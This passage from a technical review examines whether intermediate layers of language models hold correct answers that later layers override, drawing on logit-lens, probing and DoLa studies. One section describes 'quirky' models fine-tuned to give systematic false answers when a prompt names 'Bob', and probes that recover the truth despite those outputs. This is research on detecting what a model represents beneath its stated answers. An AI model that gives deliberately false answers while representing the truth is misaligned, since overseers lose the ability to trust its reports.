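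Its combined score on TruthfulQA's written answers also rose from 37% to 79%, but this is weaker evidence. The model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why it was uncertain, which the judges counted as both truthful and informative.

These are the strongest positive results on recent models, and they show that contrasting two computations in one model can improve its answers. But the damaged model runs nearly to the end of the network, so its output is not an intermediate readout. The method also moves away from that output, on the assumption that it is less accurate than the full model's.

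### Confident errors

Huang and colleagues tested whether DoLa could remove wrong answers that a model gives with near certainty. On 4,422 questions, it reduced these errors in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from 324 to 297 (8.3%) while keeping 97.1% of the right answers. This was the best result among five methods that require no retraining, including asking the model to correct itself and taking a majority vote over ten samples.

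The net effect may be negative. If the model originally had more than 931 right answers (21% of the questions), losing 2.9% of them would outweigh the removal of 27 errors. Similar models in the paper answered about half of the full question set correctly. However, DoLa may also have corrected some less confident errors, which these figures leave out.

Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the late layers, where the wrong answer's lead starts to grow before the contrast can help. A simpler explanation is DoLa's own filter. If a confident error is a single token, that token has a probability of at least 95% and every other token has at most 5%. With α = 0.1, the filter discards anything below 9.5%, so DoLa can only choose the wrong token, whatever the earlier layers contain.

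## Hidden knowledge or an answer that ignores the prompt?

If the readout at layer 16 is "Canberra" and the final output is "Sydney", the model may have found the correct answer by layer 16, and later layers may have replaced it. We can call this the override reading. Halawi and colleagues had it in mind when they conjectured that a model given false examples knows the right answer. *CoRect* (2026) applies it to conflicts between a model's memory and its context. The paper reports that correct tokens often reached a high probability in intermediate layers and then lost it, and concludes that the model had retrieved the knowledge but did not express it.

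Alternatively, layer 16 may not yet have incorporated the misleading part of the prompt. Its readout would then be the model's default answer, which comes from training and is the one the model would give without that part. This default would be right when the prompt is misleading and the training text was not, but wrong when the prompt contains information the model lacks.

### Where the two readings part

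Both readings predict the same curve on a misleading prompt, with the right answer in the middle and the wrong one at the end. Other experiments can separate them:

| Experiment | Override reading predicts | Default reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt corrects a false default | The intermediate answer is already right | The intermediate answer is the false default |
| The user deliberately gives labels new meanings | The intermediate answer uses the new meanings | The intermediate answer uses the old ones |
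| The same model answers with no context | The intermediate answers can be better | The intermediate answers match, mistakes included |
| The experimenter changes the decoded signal | The model's answers change, at least on ordinary prompts | No particular result |

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" by default when asked for the capital of Australia, and the prompt quotes an encyclopaedia entry naming Canberra. If the readout at layer 16 is still "Sydney" but the final output is "Canberra", stopping there gives the wrong answer.

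The off-by-one sums that Ye and colleagues studied are an example of new meanings. The intermediate readouts reflected the new rule only in the late layers, so a user who wanted answers that followed the rule needed those layers. This favours the default reading.

The last row tests whether the decoded signal affects the model's behavior at all. Saying that the model knows the answer implies that the answer has some effect on its behavior, but a default answer that later layers discard may have no effect.

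### How often a prompt must mislead before early exit pays

GPT-J's results with false examples put a price on ignoring the prompt. Stopping after layer 16 costs 65.54 − 64.00 = 1.54 points when the labels are correct and gains 47.72 − 37.42 = 10.30 points when they are permuted. If a share q of prompts has permuted labels and the rest have correct ones, stopping early for every prompt pays when

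10.30 q > 1.54 (1 − q), or q > 1.54 / 11.84 = 13%.

At 20% misleading prompts, the net gain is 0.8 points. The same calculation for the other two models uses the exit layers in the main table by Halawi and colleagues:

| Model | Change with correct labels | Change with permuted labels | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −1.54 | +10.30 | 13% |
| GPT2-XL | −0.51 | +2.66 | 16% |
| GPT-NeoX | +0.47 | +0.87 | 0% |

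These thresholds are rough because the changes with correct labels are small and uncertain. The break-even share would be about 5% if GPT-J's true loss were 0.5 points, and about 20% if it were 2.5 points.

The calculation also assumes that permuted labels are mistakes. On a task with two labels, an answer that is wrong by the ordinary meaning is right by the swapped one, so every point gained under one standard is lost under the other. If half of the swaps were deliberate, the net gain on prompts with swapped labels would be zero.

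The strict version of the default reading is wrong for GPT-J, because layer 16 uses the examples in the prompt. Its accuracy drops from 64.0% to 47.7% when the examples have wrong labels, which is more than half of the full model's drop. If the layer ignored the examples, their labels would not affect its accuracy. The default reading can be right only in a weaker form, in which layer 16 uses the examples less than the full model does.

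Removing a head that copies labels from similar examples lowers accuracy slightly when the labels are correct and raises it much more when they are wrong, but this difference doesn't show whether the model has hidden knowledge or is ignoring the prompt either. When the labels are correct, the head will often repeat an answer the model already favours, so removing it changes little, whereas a wrong label that it copies conflicts with that answer.

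A more decisive test would check whether layer 16, given false examples, makes the same mistakes as the full model given none. Halawi and colleagues plotted accuracy by layer with no examples in the prompt, but two averages can agree while the answers to individual questions differ. If the mistakes are the same, a developer who distrusts the examples can delete them and run the full model.

### When a prompt contradicts memory

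Studies of conflict between a model's memory and its context use prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Earlier work found attention heads that favour the recalled fact. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* whether these heads respond to falsehood or simply to repetition.

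When the prompt contained true statements instead, the heads suppressed those too. The heads promote the true answer on a false prompt only because they suppress copying in general. Replacing "Redefine" with "This is true" or "Pretend the following is true" did not change which answer the important heads in GPT-2 promoted.

The default reading predicts this pattern, in which one mechanism helps when the prompt is false and hurts when it is true. But the two GPT-2 heads studied most closely are in the last two of the model's 12 layers. Late layers therefore contain some components that counteract the prompt's influence and others that copy from the prompt, and stopping early removes both.

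Methods designed to make models more factual show a similar trade-off. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 chat models altered facts, such as "The official language of US is German", and asked questions whose answers depended on them. With three worked examples in the prompt, DoLa lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.5% to 52.3% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 78.3% to 58.3%. TruthX, which edits hidden states to make answers more truthful, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MC1 on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2% but lowered its score on altered facts to 26.7%.

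The test counts the altered fact in the prompt as the right answer, so a method that makes a model more truthful about the world should score lower on it. But a method that strengthens stored answers may also override true updates, because it has no obvious way to distinguish a recent correction from an invented one.

However, the DoLa result is not evidence that early layers favour the stored answer. DoLa subtracts an early readout, so if that readout had favoured the stored answer, the subtraction should have helped the answer in the prompt. Instead, Bi and colleagues found that the methods they tested lowered the logits of the answers in the prompt and raised those of the stored answers.

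Sometimes the model never forms the default answer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested seven models that accept both text and images on facts that each model could recall correctly. The prompt stated a false version of a fact and then identified its subject by name or by picture. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memorised answer 4% of the time if the prompt named the work and 52% of the time if it showed a picture.

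To find the cause, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement. The models then moved strongly towards the memorised answer. Restoring the MLP outputs from the normal run, with attention still blocked, removed most of that shift. So when the subject is named, early attention to the false statement weakens the MLPs that would otherwise recall the fact. When the subject is pictured, the models need more layers to recognise it, so the suppression comes too late to prevent the memorised answer.

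For the named subjects, the context changes the recall itself, much as the user's opinion did in the sycophancy experiments of Chen and colleagues. Neither reading fits this well, because the model forms neither a true answer that later layers override nor a default answer before the prompt takes effect. The gap between names and pictures was small in one of the seven models, Gemma-3-27B, so the timing may vary between models.

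### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In the experiments so far, the researchers had to infer what the model knew. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained the knowledge into the models. They fine-tuned eight models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". On addition problems, for example, they trained the models to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high if the prompt mentioned "Bob".

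They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and applied them to Bob's, where they differ. They also chose the layer without using Bob's prompts, taking the earliest one at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's. To measure how well the probes tracked the truth for Bob, they used

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

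The floor is the accuracy, measured against the truth on Bob's prompts, of a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is the score of a last-layer probe trained on the truth and tested on Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and 75% when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In later layers, some probes began to track Bob's false answers instead of the truth.

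On the default reading, the name "Bob" has not yet affected the answer in the middle layers, which would explain the results there. This explanation works less well for the last layer, where a probe trained with true labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 on Alice's. By then the model has plainly used the name, since it gives Bob's answer, yet the truth can still be decoded. This result also counts against the idea that late layers erase the truth.

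Some of Bob's errors require the model to work out the right answer first. A model can't add one to the first digit of a sum without computing the sum, so it is unsurprising that the sum can be found inside it. But when judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never", which doesn't require the right answer. A simple probe recovered 83% of the gap on this task and 74% on addition, so the models still computed the right answer even though Bob's rule didn't require it.

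Fine-tuning may have encouraged this, because the same weights also had to answer truthfully for Alice. A model that makes an ordinary mistake may not be able to give the right answer. The capitals dataset also shows how artificial the setup is. Bob was supposed to name a region's most populous city as its capital, as in answering Sydney for Australia, but the models barely learned to make this error.

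Later work has reused the design. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats it on recurrent networks, which process text by updating a running state. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as a benchmark. It also counts false positives, where a method reports hidden knowledge that isn't there, because a method that always reported hidden knowledge would otherwise score well.

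### Images that contradict a habit

Models that answer questions about images can show the reverse of the default pattern, with the prompt's information in the middle layers and the habitual answer at the end. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures from the VLMBias benchmark. Each pair has a normal picture and one edited to change a familiar count, such as by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones.

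They trained a probe at each layer to read the count from the last position of the prompt. In 49.8% of the failures where the model gave the familiar count, the probe put more than 50% of its probability on the true count at some accurate intermediate layer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. Later readouts then favoured the default answer, the familiar "two legs", so middle layers do not always hold the default.

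This is a clear case of overriding only if the late layers use what the probe found. Zhou and colleagues copied the last position's state from the run on an edited picture into the run on the normal one. Through the middle layers, this hardly changed the margin between the two counts. The shift rose from 0.067 to 0.223 during layer 27, with almost all of the increase in the attention block, and reached 0.301 at the output.

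Copying the last state reproduces the answer to the edited picture, so the extra leg's full contribution to the output margin is 0.301. Very little of that passes through the middle state that the probe reads. The late attention block may read the image positions again, which the copying left unchanged. If so, the late layers did not use the true count that could be decoded at the last position.

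*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) applied the logit lens, rather than a probe, to a picture that leads people to misjudge where a line would hit. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the correct digit, "1", ranked first in layers 35 to 45, with a probability of 40% to 50%. When the reply began "The line would hit the", later layers replaced it with "5", the answer people tend to give. But the experiment used only ten trials per wording, and because the correct digit was "1", a general preference for "1" in those layers would produce the same result.

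*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared ten such models. They encoded the visual evidence about as strongly when they answered from learned associations as when they answered from the picture, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. The paper infers that the models fail at choosing between answers rather than at encoding the image. It also reports, as a main finding, that a model is usually right when the visual answer wins at the final layer, but this is close to true by definition.

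### Errors that are still readable in the final logits

A correct answer in the hidden state may also be recoverable from the final logits, in which case no late layer has hidden it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

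The model's final logits did nearly as well as the probe. The difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits had an AUROC of 0.89, but it favored "YES" so strongly that the model always answered "YES". Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the final logits shrank to less than 0.01.

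Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish a badly placed threshold, where the final logits still rank the answers well, from concealment, where only a probe ranks them well. If neither the logits nor a probe ranks them well, they find no sign that the model has the answer. A badly placed threshold can't explain most of GPT-J's gap, because calibrated accuracy already corrects for a constant preference at the last layer. It could explain the results behind many claims that compare a probe with the model's printed answer.

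*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example of why such comparisons mislead. Suppose A and B are each the right answer half the time. The final logit of A is always 0, while that of B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right, so the model always answers A. A probe of the hidden state can be right on every error, but so can a rule that uses only the final logits and answers B whenever B's logit is above −1.5.

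Their main experiment is the hardest to explain as the probe reading a default answer. The prompt lists six pairs of an entity and a task, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belongs to one of the entities. The pairs are random, so no default from training could supply the answer. Pythia-1.4B was wrong on 272 of 400 trials, and a probe identified the right task in 225 of those. The best layer's probe beat the last layer's by 32 percentage points.

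They then pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, which raised accuracy from 32% to 75%. They had used the correct answers to train the probe, but did not use them in this step. So correct information from the prompt can be available in the middle layers even when the output is wrong.

It is less clear whether late layers discard that information. On a separate set of errors, a decoder trained on the last hidden state did no better than one trained on the final logits, though each had only 20 training examples per answer. The successful push also doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because the intervention works for almost any target, much like the edits to the final state that Ruscio and Thompson tried. Early in training, pushing towards the right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's guess repaired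 only 56.

### Readable answers in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, an answer readable from its intermediate layers may be the next thing the model will write, rather than a hidden conclusion or a default. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon trained two sets of probes at the same positions in the reasoning, one to predict the next candidate the text would mention and the other to predict the final answer.

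One test on a synthetic puzzle applied the probes at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. It included only cases where the model had not yet named the right candidate and went on to answer correctly. The probes identified the upcoming wrong candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 86.7% and 24.0%. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it, with the probes' accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion to 86% one token before.

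Han and colleagues also swapped the states that came before two different candidates in the same text. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap. So a state can control which candidate the model names next with little visible effect on its final answer. Their attempt to steer the final answer directly failed their own check, so they draw no causal conclusion about that answer.

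The pattern reversed on multiple-choice exam questions. In Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, probes beat their baselines by 63 points for the final answer and 23 for the next option mentioned. The probes could often read the final answer before the text mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe gave the model's own choice 80% of the time and the correct letter 12%. The model, task, positions and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

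Stopping a model's reasoning at the first readable answer risks capturing an option that the model would go on to evaluate and discard.

### What knowing would require

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
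- Coherence: it gives compatible results for a statement, its negation and its paraphrases.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Each is a matter of degree, and accuracy alone is weak evidence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test data of a published truth probe, and its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent, meaning that a state represents the truth only if it could, in principle, be wrong about it.

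Ruscio and Thompson avoid the word "knows" altogether, because different tests of knowledge disagree about which facts a model has.

The best case for hidden knowledge rests on more than decodability. The truth remains decodable when the model gives Bob's false answers, even when his rule doesn't require it, and the random pairs show that the decodable answer can come from the prompt itself. Halawi and colleagues add that a correct logit-lens readout lies along a direction the model later decodes from, which is not guaranteed for a probe. Removing five copying heads also recovered part of GPT-J's accuracy under false labels, so the remaining network can produce the better answer when run normally.

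Those who think intermediate layers return a default answer that ignores the prompt can accept all of these results. A default learned in training counts as knowledge, but they argue that a layer returning it has not identified the prompt as false. In the false-label experiments, the stored meaning of the labels always matches the truth, so high accuracy can't show which of the two a layer follows. The attention heads that resist false statements also resist true ones. When a user suggests a wrong answer, the right answer often doesn't rank first at any layer, so later layers have no correct answer to override.

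GPT-J's layer 16 meets the four requirements only in part. It beats chance under permuted labels, which supports accuracy, and one exit layer works for nearly all of the datasets, which supports uniformity. The lens reads directions that the output also uses, but this is weaker evidence than showing that later layers rely on the answer. Testing coherence would take a new experiment, in which the same false examples precede a review, a paraphrase of it and a version with the opposite meaning. A layer that tracks the review's sentiment should give the same answer for the paraphrase and switch its answer for the opposite version. Repeating the test with labels that the user has openly redefined would show whether the layer can follow the prompt when the prompt is right.
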